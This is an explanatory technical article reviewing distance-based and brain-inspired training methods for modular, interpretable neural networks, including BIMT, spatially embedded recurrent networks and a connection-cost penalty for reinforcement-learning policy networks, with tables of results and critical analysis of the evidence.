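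After training with BIMT, the connections formed a tree with three main branches, which Liu and colleagues call modules A, B and C. The learned values placed the 59 numbers around a circle in A and B, and in a three-dimensional bow tie in C. The full network had 100% accuracy. Removing A cut this to 15.25%, removing B to 29.33%, and removing C to 33.67%.

Liu and colleagues compare the three modules to voters whose majority corrects errors, but the results fit better with modules that each supply part of the evidence. If each module could find the answer alone and the majority decided, the remaining two would still agree after one was removed, and accuracy would stay near 100%. On a circle, adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles, but neighbouring numbers are only about 6° apart. If a circle scores each candidate by the cosine of its angle from the correct sum, the right answer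 scores 1 and the nearest wrong ones score 0.994. Another circle that orders the numbers differently gives high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores makes the right answer stand out. With one module gone, some wrong answers may score nearly as well as the right one on all the remaining modules.

The modules are therefore easy to see, but all three work on every sum rather than each handling a separate part of the task. In a policy network, a similar result would mean that disabling one module damages all of the agent's behaviour instead of only, say, its movement left and right.

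Another experiment shows a different risk of over-interpreting a tidy diagram. The task was to combine permutations of four objects, of which there are 24. BIMT left nine active values for representing a permutation, and mathematicians can represent these permutations by 3 × 3 matrices, which have nine entries. Liu and colleagues first describe this as exact agreement with theory, but in an appendix they report searching for the best linear match between the nine learned values and the matrix entries. From each of 100 random starting points, the best match left 56% of the squared size of the learned values unexplained. The network had found a different representation, so the matching number of values doesn't explain how it works.

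### Images and a small transformer

For images of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues arranged each layer's neurons as a flat grid in three-dimensional space and fixed the pixels in their original positions. During training, the network lost its connections to the outer pixels, which are always blank. The output neurons for 1 and 7 ended up next to each other, probably because the digits look alike.

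*Growing Brains* (2023) extended BIMT to recurrent networks, and Liu and colleagues also tried it on a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The transformer received a pair of numbers x<sub>1</sub> and wx<sub>1</sub>, followed by a new number x, and had to predict wx. Given 2 and 6, for instance, w is 3, so the answer for 1.5 is 4.5. BIMT removed many connections, which made the relevant neurons easier to find, but no single neuron in the layer they examined encoded w. Pairs of neurons encoded it nonlinearly.

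The transformer's structure also restricted the swaps. Neurons in an attention layer can swap only within the same head, one of several units that operate side by side, although whole heads can change places. Residual connections, which carry values past a layer and add them to its output, force many layers to share one ordering. Liu and colleagues also removed layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values in a layer, because it works against sparsity. The small network worked without it, but most large language models use some form of normalisation, so applying BIMT to them would require other changes besides adding a penalty term.

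### What the modules cost

The table compares results from training with no penalty, with plain L1 and with BIMT, averaged over five random starts. It also includes a simple classification task, in which the network identifies which of two interlocking crescents a point belongs to.

| Task | Result without penalty | Result with L1 | Result with BIMT | Q without penalty | Q with L1 | Q with BIMT |
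|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent parts (error) | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Shared squares (error) | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Distance between points (error) | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Two crescents (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Modular addition (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
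| Permutations (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Transformer regression (error) | 0.000078 | 0.000072 | 0.00018 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Handwritten digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Liu and colleagues describe the loss of performance as modest or absent, which is fair for the classification tasks. But BIMT made the error about eleven times as large on the distance formula and about seven times as large on the shared squares. These errors are still small in absolute terms. The typical error on the distance formula was about 0.04, for answers that can reach 2.8.

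BIMT had the highest Q on every task, but plain L1 often achieved most of the gain. With two independent parts, L1 alone accounts for about four fifths of the rise, and the uncertainty ranges of L1 and BIMT overlap. Q tends to rise as a network loses connections, so some of BIMT's lead may also come from greater sparsity. The comparison would be stronger if it included L1 networks as sparse as the BIMT networks. On the digits, nearly all the gain came from BIMT, although a Q of 0.24 is still low.

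### Which ingredient does what

To separate the effects of distance and swapping, Liu and colleagues trained a network to output x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>4</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub> and x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>4</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>. Each output needs both products, so the two products are the parts that can be computed in parallel. They compared no penalty, L1 alone, L1 with distance, L1 with swaps, and full BIMT. Full BIMT produced the two visible modules mentioned earlier, while L1 with distance and L1 with swaps each produced a fairly readable but less clear network. BIMT's error was higher than with no penalty but lower than with L1 alone. The readability ranking was a visual judgement on a single problem.

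A pruning test on the same networks gives firmer evidence. Liu and colleagues gradually set more of the smallest weights and biases to zero and measured the error. For a given number of remaining parameters, full BIMT and L1 with distance had the lowest error, below that of L1 alone, so this benefit did not require swaps. Soligo and colleagues, who adapted the method to policy networks, suggest that distance increases sparsity because every connection after a neuron's shortest one is longer and therefore penalised more.

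Under a plain L1 penalty, which ignores position, swaps should improve only the drawing of the network. *KAN 2.0* (2024) applied the same swapping method alone to ordinary trained networks. The swaps made the modules visible in a task with ten binary inputs and five outputs, where each output depended on its own pair of inputs. In a second task, which took the majority in each of three groups of three inputs and then the majority of those three results, the overall structure stayed unclear with or without swaps.

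The modules also vary from one training run to the next. For modular addition, Liu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of only 10<sup>−6</sup> to the initial parameters. The modules mostly stayed in place, but the connections from the second hidden layer to the outputs were quite different. Other random initialisations produced different trees, usually with an odd number of branches. Anyone who had worked out a network's wiring would therefore have to check it again after retraining.

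### Circuit discovery and later tests

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether BIMT helps an automated search for circuits, small parts of a network that each carry out a particular job. Nainani trained five networks on handwritten digits, one for each variant above, and looked for circuits that detect circles or straight lines.

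To find the circuit for circles, Nainani ran a network on an 8 and on a 3, then copied activations from the first run into the second, one neuron at a time, and measured how far the output still was from that for the 8. The neurons that brought it closest formed the circuit. Nainani did the same with 6 and 5, and used digits such as 4 and 9 for straight lines. The logit difference in the table is the gap between the outputs of the circuit and the full network before they are converted into probabilities, so lower is better. A sparsity closer to 1 means the circuit has fewer connections.

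| Training | Logit difference, circles | Logit difference, lines | Circuit sparsity, circles | Search time, circles (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 | 1.33 | 0.986 | 93.8 |
| L1 with distance | 1.80 | 1.47 | 0.982 | 94.3 |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 0.963 | 94.8 |
| L1 alone | 2.34 | 1.38 | 0.955 | 94.3 |
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 0.864 | 95.4 |

BIMT performed best on every measure, and Nainani concludes that it significantly improves circuit discovery, but most of the differences support that conclusion only weakly. The search was only about 2% faster than in the dense network. For lines, BIMT led plain L1 by 0.05, with an uncertainty of about 0.3 on either side. The large gap to the dense network may partly reflect scale, since penalties shrink weights and can shrink the outputs too. Accuracy doesn't have this problem, and on the digits 3 and 8, BIMT's circle circuit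 was right 97.04% of the time, compared with 96.08% for plain L1's.

The uncertainty ranges come from resampling the images for only one trained network of each kind, so they leave out variation between training runs. The two L1 variants without distance give a rough idea of the size of that variation. They should perform about equally, but swaps appear to help by 0.39 on circles and hurt by 0.31 on lines. BIMT's lead over plain L1 is larger than these differences on circles, at 1.07, but not on lines.

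It is also uncertain what the circuits detect. An 8 differs from a 3 in its left-hand strokes as well as its closed loops, and a 9 differs from a 4 mainly in having a loop, so that pair is an odd test for straight lines. Nainani warns that strong pruning might leave neurons that each respond to several unrelated features, so a smaller circuit might not be easier to understand. The swaps also raised memory use during training to almost 1.5 times that of the other variants and made training much longer.

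Liu and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning a large language model with BIMT would make it more interpretable. In June 2026, *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman) still described the method's results as limited to small-scale tasks. It also pointed out that the neuron positions are arbitrary, so distance exists only as a term in the training loss.

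In October, Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026) tested BIMT on somewhat larger networks in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, comparing it and several other methods with their own, Learned Wiring. Learned Wiring gives each neuron a position in three dimensions and connects it only to neurons in adjacent layers that lie within a fixed radius. It does not penalise connection length. During training, the prediction error moves neurons closer together where a stronger connection would help and farther apart where a weaker one would.

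Zhou and colleagues measured how well each method predicted from limited data and did not measure how readable its networks were. On five kinds of target built from functions of two inputs, Learned Wiring did better than every method that had no information about the target's structure, including BIMT. One of these targets was the sum of four independent functions, much like the problems on which BIMT had formed its clearest modules. In 17 other tasks, networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons predicted how simulated robots and other systems would move. Learned Wiring won 99 of the 119 comparisons with seven methods, including BIMT, and lost 14. On the targets built from two-input functions, freezing the neurons at their random starting positions made Learned Wiring's predictions worse, as did replacing the learned connections with a fixed random set.

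## Recurrent networks placed in space

BIMT takes its connection cost from neuroscience, but an MLP resembles a brain only loosely, because its signals pass from each layer to the next and never return. A recurrent neural network has one set of hidden neurons, any of which can connect to any other or to itself. At each time step, every hidden neuron combines the current input with the activations of the whole set one step earlier:

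$$h_t = \sigma\left(W_{\text{in}}\,x_t + W h_{t-1} + b\right)$$

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the input, h<sub>t</sub> holds the activations, and W holds the recurrent weights. The loops act as a memory. Suppose a neuron's only recurrent connection is to itself, with weight 0.9, and an input raises its activation to 1. With no further input, the activation is 0.9 one step later and about 0.35 after ten steps.

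Brain regions also connect in both directions and in loops. Neuroscientists record these connections in a connectome, which is a table like W with an entry for each pair of regions. Rovný, Akarca and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained spatially embedded recurrent neural networks*, used 246 recurrent neurons, one for each region in a brain atlas, to compare the weights directly with one person's connectome. The modularity score Q also suits these networks better than an MLP, because its random baseline assumes that any two neurons can connect, as they can in a recurrent network.

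### Distance and communicability

In 2023, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues introduced spatially embedded recurrent neural networks. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, a follow-up partly by the same researchers, describe the method. It places 100 neurons at evenly spaced points in a box, five by five by four, and keeps them there. Training minimises

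$$\ell = \ell_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\, d_{ij}\, c_{ij}$$

where d<sub>ij</sub> is the straight-line distance between two neurons and c<sub>ij</sub> is their communicability. The penalty covers only the recurrent weights. Inputs and outputs connect to every hidden neuron and have no length, so their placement cannot favour a particular split.

Communicability measures how easily a signal can get from one neuron to another by any route, direct or indirect. To calculate it, divide each absolute weight by the square root of the product of the two neurons' total connection strengths. This gives a matrix A, and

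$$C = e^{A} = I + A + \frac{A^2}{2} + \frac{A^3}{6} + \dots$$

The entries of A count direct connections, those of A² count routes through one intermediate node, and so on. The growing divisors make longer routes contribute less.

In the earlier example of two triangles with one link between them, the communicability is 0.57 or 0.64 for the links inside a triangle and 0.38 for the bridge. At equal length and weight, the bridge therefore adds less to the penalty than a link inside a triangle. The distance factor raises the penalty on connections between groups that lie far apart, while the communicability factor lowers it for connections that few other routes duplicate. Together, the two factors should favour tight local groups with a few bridges.

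### A one-step choice

The networks had to solve a small navigation problem. For 20 time steps, the input shows a goal in one of the four corners of a grid. After a delay of 10 steps, it shows two possible moves for another 20 steps. The network must remember the goal and combine it with these options to pick the move that leads closer to it. Sheeran and colleagues put chance accuracy at 25% because there are four outputs, but picking one of the two displayed moves at random should be right about half the time. They analysed only networks with an accuracy above 90%.

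Achterberg and colleagues trained the network by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. Gradient descent reduced the difference between its answer and the correct one on labelled examples. The network received no reward, and its single choice did not affect what it observed next. The "feedback" mentioned in a University of Cambridge statement is the error signal.

The main control was a network with a plain L1 penalty. Achterberg and colleagues found that their spatial networks became more modular than these controls. They also developed small-world structure, in which neighbours connect densely to one another yet any neuron can reach any other in a few steps. The usual score is

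$$\sigma_{\text{sw}} = \frac{\text{clustering} / \text{clustering in random networks}}{\text{path length} / \text{path length in random networks}}$$

A network with twice the clustering of a random one and paths 10% longer scores about 1.8, and anything above 1 counts as small-world.

Akarca said in the Cambridge statement that the system's wiring cost was much lower than that of a typical AI system. This wiring cost applies only within the simulated space. On an ordinary processor, a weight between distant neurons takes no more energy to use than one between neighbours, so shorter connections save energy only on hardware where those lengths are physical distances.

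Individual neurons were less specialised than the wiring might suggest. According to the University of Cambridge, the same neuron could respond to a mixture of the task's features at different moments. Finding a module in such a network therefore does not show that all its neurons share a single function.

### Whether distance is enough

Béna and Goodman note that in two earlier studies, minimising connection costs produced modules only with an additional regularisation or optimisation technique. To separate the effects of distance and communicability, Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with each of four penalties: plain L1, L1 with distance, L1 with communicability, and L1 with both. Networks trained with plain L1 also became more modular during training, but less so than those with both factors. In an example network with both, stronger weights tended to lie on shorter connections,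 though only weakly (the correlation was −0.28 at the end of training). L1 allows many different modular layouts, and adding distance restricts them to those with short connections.

Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, compared penalties that multiplied weight by both distance and communicability with penalties that used distance alone. Their main networks had 312 neurons, placed either on an artificial grid or at the measured positions of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. Every version that used both factors had a small-world score of about 1.5 to 2.5, while those that used distance alone stayed near 1.

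This is only weak evidence that working networks need communicability to develop small-world structure, because several of the networks hadn't learned their tasks. With random starting weights on the artificial grid, the combined distance and communicability penalty reached 62% accuracy on the one-step choice, no better than plain L1. Accuracy stayed at chance on two other tasks. Since Sheeran and colleagues got above 90% with the same kind of penalty, the fixed penalty strength may have been too high here.

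The networks that learned all three tasks started from weights based on the mouse's recorded neural activity. When the penalty included both distance and communicability, they reached 92% on the one-step choice and a Q of about 0.4 to 0.5. Another version kept the distance penalty but replaced the communicability factor with a term that made the overall distribution of communicability resemble the mouse's. This version reached 98.5%, but its Q was much lower and its small-world score was close to a random network's, even though its weights were more concentrated on a few connections. A distance penalty can therefore produce a sparse network that works well but has hardly any modules.

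Using distances from a real brain also affects the neurons' activity. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a memory task, with one neuron for each of 100 regions of the left hemisphere. They then used the networks' activity to predict brain scans of people doing a different memory task. Only networks with a penalty based on the distances between regions did better than chance. Scrambling the regions' positions while keeping the spatial smoothness weakened the prediction but did not eliminate it, so some of the match came from neighbouring neurons behaving alike.

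These networks had an accuracy of 76%, compared with 92% for unconstrained ones. The distance penalty probably did not cause this drop. Beyh and colleagues also restricted the spatial networks so that inputs entered only through visual regions and outputs were read only from association regions, and networks with this restriction but no penalty got 74%. Adding the penalty almost halved the training time needed for performance to level off.

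### Twenty tasks on a grid

*Growing Brains* tested the recurrent version of BIMT on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks share subtasks, so it would make sense for a network to have one group of neurons for each subtask and reuse it across tasks. As with the one-step choice, training used correct answers rather than rewards.

The network had 400 hidden neurons on a 20 × 20 grid. The distance between the neuron in row i and column j and the one in row m and column n is

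$$d = \frac{|i - m| + |j - n|}{20}$$

so neighbours are 0.05 apart and opposite corners 1.9. This is the formula in the workshop version, Liu, Khona and colleagues, in *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks*. The longer preprint divides by 400, which must be a misprint, since it reports a group of fairly strong connections at a distance of about 0.6 and no two neurons could then be more than 0.095 apart.

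Each recurrent weight adds |w|(1 + Ad) to the penalty, where d is the distance between the neurons it connects, while input and output weights get a plain L1 penalty. With A = 1, as in the main experiment, a weight between neurons in opposite corners is penalised 2.9 times as much as an equally large weight from a neuron to itself. BIMT's swaps also move neurons to positions where the penalty is lower.

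To find functional clusters, Liu, Khona and colleagues measured how much each neuron's activity varied within each task. This gives every neuron a profile of 20 numbers, and neurons with similar profiles form a cluster. The clustering doesn't use the neurons' positions, so it would not by itself make neurons in the same cluster sit together on the grid.

About 100 of the 400 neurons varied enough to count as important, and most of these lay near the middle of the grid. Liu, Khona and colleagues counted a neuron as isolated if none of its eight neighbours belonged to its functional cluster, and also measured the average size of the clusters. They compared both numbers with those from 10,000 random rearrangements of the important neurons. Under BIMT, the clusters were smaller and fewer neurons were isolated than random placement would plausibly produce. Networks with an L1 penalty or no penalty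 resembled their random rearrangements.

The L1 networks' failure is unsurprising because L1 ignores position. The comparison shows that BIMT puts neurons with similar functions near each other, but not that it creates the functions, because networks trained on many tasks can form functional clusters even when no distances are defined between neurons. Neither measure tests whether a cluster can work independently of the others. Liu, Khona and colleagues tested clustering at only one BIMT penalty strength, so it is unknown whether functional and spatial clusters coincide more closely as the penalty rises.

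A network can solve these 20 tasks with no recurrent connections except from each neuron to itself, which makes them an easy case for forming separate modules. In an appendix, *Growing Brains* therefore adds 84 harder tasks that need connections between neurons. The neurons again clustered by function, this time along a line instead of a grid. BIMT gave a better trade-off between error and sparsity than L1 on the 20 tasks with the two-dimensional grid, but the two were about equal on the 84 tasks.

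### Neurons that move

In all these networks, distance only adds a penalty. If gradient descent could also choose the positions, it would probably pull all the neurons together, and the pressure towards modules would disappear. Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, avoid this by using distance to set how long signals take to arrive. Their neurons communicate in brief pulses called spikes, and each spike arrives after a delay equal to the distance between the two neurons.

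Delays help with recognising speech, where the timing of sounds matters. If a later arrival would reduce the error, the two neurons should move apart, and if an earlier one would, they should move closer. Each neuron has many connections, so its movement has to balance all of them. For the horizontal position x<sub>i</sub>, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{x_i - x_j}{d_{ij}}\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial d_{ij}} + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial d_{ji}}\right)$$

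where the two derivatives in brackets are for the delays in the two directions. With 128 hidden neurons on a plane, the network learns 256 coordinates instead of 16,384 separate delays.

Mészáros and colleagues trained the networks to recognise spoken digits in English and German. They compared networks with freely learned delays to networks with learned positions and either a plain L1 penalty or an L1 penalty scaled by distance. They divided the distances by their mean to make the two penalties about equally strong overall. The scaled penalty acted only on the weights and didn't directly move the neurons closer together.

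As Mészáros and colleagues raised the penalty strength, only the networks with a distance penalty became steadily more modular. In the other two kinds, modularity rose but peaked before the strongest setting, so learning positions was not enough to keep it rising. At the strongest setting, though, removing every recurrent connection from these two kinds did not reduce their accuracy. Modularity means little when the connections do nothing, so the comparison is more informative at intermediate strengths. Accuracy fell as the penalty rose.

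The distance penalty also gave the most efficient wiring, but plain L1 gave higher clustering, meaning more triangles of strongly connected neurons. A network can have many such triangles without being divided into separate groups.

A neuron's position had some link to its function. Inputs for similar sound frequencies connected mostly to hidden neurons in the same area, and a linear model could predict a neuron's position from its input weights. But Mészáros and colleagues say the exact roles of groups of nearby neurons remain unclear. They suggest that recognising digits may be too simple a task to need specialised modules.

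### Neighbours that respond alike

*A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization* (Margalit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applies spatial pressure to neurons' activity instead of their weights. It gives the neurons in each layer of an image-recognition network fixed positions on a flat sheet, then adds a loss term that encourages nearby neurons to have more strongly correlated responses than distant ones. The method does not assign lengths to weights or penalise long connections.

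Training produced maps similar to those in the visual system of primates. In an early layer, the preferred angle of lines changed smoothly across the sheet, and a later layer had patches that responded mainly to categories such as faces or places. Median accuracy on an object recognition test was 43.9%, compared with 48.5% without the spatial term. The connections needed between areas also became shorter, even though the loss did not reward this.

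Such a map would show someone inspecting a network where to look for a function. But neurons that respond alike may still depend on strong connections from other parts of the network, so disabling one patch could disrupt other functions besides the one it appears to handle.

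## A distance penalty for policy networks

Liu and colleagues trained their networks on correct answers. A reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards instead, and its policy also determines what data it collects. If a penalty severely impairs the policy early in training, the agent may never reach its goal and so have no reward to learn from.

Mastikhina (2024), in *Examining Bio-Inspired Approaches for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tried limits on wire length as one of four brain-inspired changes meant to help reinforcement-learning agents that must keep learning. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, instead used a distance penalty to split a policy network into modules that a person can identify. The first version of their study appeared in January 2025, and a June revision changed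 the penalty and added steps to the training.

### The January penalty

The first version multiplies each weight's absolute value by the distance between the two neurons it connects:

$$L_{cc} = \lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}^{l}|, \qquad d_{ij} = \sqrt{(x_i - x_j)^2 + (y_{l-1} - y_l)^2}$$

Here l numbers the layers of weights, i is a neuron in the layer before those weights, and j is a neuron in the layer after them. As in BIMT, the neurons of a layer share a height y and start evenly spaced along x. Every layer is about one unit wide, whether it holds four neurons or 32. Unlike BIMT's penalty, this one leaves out the biases.

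BIMT measures a connection's length by adding the sideways distance to the gap between layers, whereas this formula uses the straight-line distance. If the layers are one unit apart, as in the revised version, a vertical connection has length 1 and one that crosses the whole width has length √2, or about 1.41. The longest connection is therefore pulled toward zero only 41% more strongly than the shortest, compared with 16 times as strongly in the BIMT example with a gap of 0.1. A penalty that differs so little between long and short connections encourages sparsity much more than locality.

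### The revised penalty

The revised version subtracts a constant d<sub>s</sub> from each distance and puts the result inside a logarithm:

$$L_{cc} = \lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{i,j} \log\left(1 + (d_{ij} - d_s)\,|w_{ij}^{l}|\right)$$

The distance formula printed with this version adds the two layer coordinates instead of subtracting them. That must be a mistake, because Soligo and colleagues give the range of distances as 1 to 1.41, which requires subtraction.

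With d<sub>s</sub> at 0.95, the factor that multiplies the weight ranges from 0.05 to 0.464. The table gives the penalty on a weight of 1 before multiplying by λ.

| Sideways distance | Length d | January penalty | d − 0.95 | Revised penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| 0.25 | 1.031 | 1.031 | 0.081 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 1.118 | 1.118 | 0.168 | 0.155 |
| 0.75 | 1.250 | 1.250 | 0.300 | 0.262 |
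| 1 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0.464 | 0.381 |

The penalty for the longest connection is now almost eight times the penalty for the vertical one. The penalty also rises slowly at first. It is 0.078 for a connection that runs a quarter of the way across the network and 0.381 for one that runs all the way. Neurons therefore have some freedom to connect within a neighbourhood.

For the same λ, the penalty under the revised formula is about 20 times smaller for a vertical weight of 1 and about four times smaller for the longest weight of 1, so the values of λ in the two versions are not comparable.

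### What the logarithm does

Write a for d − d<sub>s</sub>. The slope of the penalty with respect to one nonzero weight is

$$\frac{\partial L_{cc}}{\partial w} = \lambda\,\frac{a\,\mathrm{sign}(w)}{1 + a|w|}$$

Gradient descent moves the weight against this slope, so the penalty always pulls the weight toward zero. The pull has strength λa near zero and weakens as the weight grows. For the longest connection, where a = 0.464, the pull is 0.464λ near zero, 0.317λ at a weight of 1 and 0.082λ at a weight of 10. Under the January penalty, the pull does not depend on the weight's size.

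This makes the penalty lower for one large weight than for two half-sized ones. Two of the longest connections with weights of 0.5 have a combined penalty of 0.417, while a single one with a weight of 1 has a penalty of 0.381. L1 penalises both arrangements equally. Suppose two such connections do the same job, so only the sum of their weights matters, and training happens to move them from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4. Their combined penalty falls to 0.416. The penalty now pulls the smaller weight towards zero with a strength of 0.392λ and the larger one with 0.363λ, so the smaller one shrinks faster. If the task keeps their sum at 1, the difference between them grows until one weight is 1 and the other is zero.

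The effect is much weaker for short connections. The total penalty on two vertical weights of 0.5 is only about 1% higher than on one weight of 1, compared with 9% higher for the longest connections. When a|w| is small, log(1 + a|w|) is nearly equal to a|w|, so the penalty on short connections with moderate weights is close to a distance-weighted L1 penalty.

The logarithm also makes distance matter less for large weights. The pull on the longest connection is 9.3 times that on a vertical one when the weights are near zero, 6.7 times at a weight of 1, and 2.5 times at a weight of 10. For very large weights, the pull approaches λ/|w| whatever the distance. The penalty therefore pulls relatively weakly on a long connection that has become strong. This protects connections the policy needs, but could also preserve an unnecessary one that grew early in training.

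### Choosing the subtracted distance

The constant d<sub>s</sub> sets how much the penalty depends on distance. The ratio in this table compares the pull on the longest connection with the pull on a vertical one when both weights are close to zero.

| d<sub>s</sub> | Factor, vertical | Factor, longest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.414 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.914 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.514 | 5.1 |
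| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.464 | 9.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.424 | 42 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.414 | unlimited |

At d<sub>s</sub> = 1, the weights of vertical connections could take any value without affecting the penalty, so nothing would remove the useless ones. In two neighbouring layers of 32 neurons, each neuron has one partner directly opposite. Its connection to the neuron beside that partner would have a penalty factor of about 0.0005, roughly a hundredth of the factor at d<sub>s</sub> = 0.95. The trained network would probably keep a band of short connections that do nothing, and a person reading its diagram would have to work out which connections matter.

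The formula stops working properly when d<sub>s</sub> is above 1. At d<sub>s</sub> = 1.05 the vertical factor is −0.05, so a larger weight would lower the loss, and at a weight of 20 the formula would take the logarithm of zero. Keeping d<sub>s</sub> a little below 1 strongly favours short connections while still penalising every connection to some degree.

### Moving the neurons

The penalty can reduce a connection's weight but not its length, so Soligo and colleagues also use neuron relocation, a technique from BIMT. At fixed intervals, they search for a better position for each of the ten neurons with the strongest connections in every hidden layer.

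With 32 neurons in a layer, that means 310 candidate exchanges. The ten neurons are almost a third of this layer but would be 1% of a layer of 1,000, so a larger network would need to consider more neurons each time or relocate them more often to get the same coverage.

Using the straight-line distance removes one of the ways BIMT can get stuck. The chain that BIMT's swaps could not improve has its input and output at the right edge and its two hidden neurons at the left. With d<sub>s</sub> = 0.95 and all three weights at 1, its revised penalty is 0.811. Moving the first hidden neuron to the middle of its layer replaces one long and one vertical connection with two of medium length, which lowers the penalty to 0.692. Moving the second one to a point three quarters of the way across then lowers it to 0.311. Each move requires an unused neuron to swap with. Relocation still works on one layer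 at a time and can get stuck in other ways.

Soligo and colleagues describe the procedure only for hidden layers, but in the January networks the input features and output actions also changed places, and the horizontal coordinates ended up on the same side as the left and right moves. As with BIMT, this weakens Di Ferdinando and colleagues' objection to fixed layouts, because the experimenters did not have to know in advance which inputs belonged together.

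### Adding the penalty to PPO

Soligo and colleagues penalise only the actor, whose total loss is

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{PPO}} + L_{cc}$$

where ℓ<sub>PPO</sub> is the ordinary loss for the actor. The critic is a separate MLP that has no role once training is over, so there is little reason to make it readable. Penalising it could also do harm, because worse estimates of the return would give the actor worse advantages to learn from. The separation between the networks is important here. Some implementations of PPO let the actor and critic share their first layers, and a penalty on those layers would constrain both.

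In the January experiments, the agent gathered 2,048 frames at a time, 128 from each of 16 parallel copies of the environment. Training then went through each batch 16 times, splitting it into eight parts each time, which makes 128 updates per batch and about 310,000 over a run of 5 million frames. The penalty contributed to every update, including the early ones, when the agent had rarely reached the goal and the reward gave little guidance on how to change the weights.

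The revised method therefore introduces the penalty gradually. Setting every weight to zero minimises the connection cost, but the agent's choice of action then no longer depends on what it observes. PPO's loss also includes a small bonus for varied actions, which is largest when the agent picks all actions with equal probability. Before the agent has learned anything useful, both terms favour a policy that ignores observations and picks actions uniformly at random. Starting with a weak penalty gives the agent time to learn some useful connections from the reward. Liu and colleagues also started with a weak penalty, but theirs rose in a single step and later dropped.

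### Pruning and fine-tuning

Training with the penalty leaves many weights close to zero but seldom exactly zero. The penalty pulls each weight toward zero with the same strength however small the weight is, so one update can carry a weight past zero and the next brings it back. Soligo and colleagues set these negligible weights to zero by pruning the network at a threshold of 1%.

The January version used pruning as a test instead of a training step. Soligo and colleagues set a growing share of the smallest weights and biases to zero, layer by layer, because typical sizes differ between layers. They could remove 85% of the parameters from the penalised networks without lowering the mean return, compared with 10% for networks trained by PPO alone. With 90% removed, the PPO-only networks did no better than random actions. Networks trained with plain L1 also tolerated heavy pruning, so the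 test shows that the penalised networks are sparse but gives no evidence that penalising distance made them sparse.

After pruning, training continues without the penalty. The penalty removes weak connections, but it also makes useful ones smaller than is best for the task. For example, suppose the task loss depends on one weight as 0.005(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. With λ = 0.01 and d<sub>s</sub> = 0.95, the total loss is lowest when the weight is 0.95 on a vertical connection and 0.64 on the longest one, which is weakened but survives. Once the penalty is gone, both weights can return to 1.

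During fine-tuning, the loss no longer discourages connections between modules, so pruned connections could return. The pruned weights have to stay at zero to guarantee that the modules remain as separate as pruning left them.

In the January version, Soligo and colleagues suggested training the policy normally and encouraging modules only during fine-tuning. That would let the agent learn without interference, but the penalty would have to separate an already trained network into modules. In the revised version, they create the modules first and then try to recover performance.

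The division of training time between the two phases is unclear. The main text gives 4 million frames with the penalty and 2 million of fine-tuning (67% and 33%). The appendix gives 80% and 20%, which would be 4.8 million and 1.2 million frames if the total is 6 million. The difference could affect the results, since longer fine-tuning gives performance more time to recover, so anyone repeating the experiments should try both splits.

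### Which parts of the method matter

The January version showed four trained networks side by side: one with plain L1, one with L1 and relocation, one with distance-weighted L1, and one with all three. Only the last split into two clearly visible parts. That comparison has the same weakness as the visual ranking by Liu and colleagues, because relocation changes where neurons appear in a diagram.

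The revised version replaces this with two measurements that don't depend on where the neurons sit in the diagram. Isolation is the share of a module's total connection weight that stays inside the module. Correlation alignment measures how well modules found from the weights match those found from correlated activity.

| Ingredient | Isolation | Correlation alignment | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
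| Weighting by distance | Higher, with less effect under strong penalties | Higher | – |
| Relocation | Higher, with less effect under strong penalties | No increase | Recovered |

The effect of relocation on isolation is the more informative result. Swapping positions does not change the connections, so it can raise isolation only by changing which connections are long, and therefore which ones the penalty shrinks in later updates. The gain shows that relocation affects what the network learns as well as how it looks.

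The effect may be smaller under strong penalties because these already remove most unnecessary connections, including those between modules, which leaves less for distance and relocation to improve. Clune and colleagues found something similar in the retina task, where penalising the number of connections was enough to produce modules.

Correlation alignment is a closer measure of what the neurons do, although neurons can be active together without doing the same job. Distance weighting improved this measure. Relocation made the structural modules more separate but did not make them match the patterns of activity any better. If the goal is modules with distinct functions, there is better evidence for distance weighting than for relocation.

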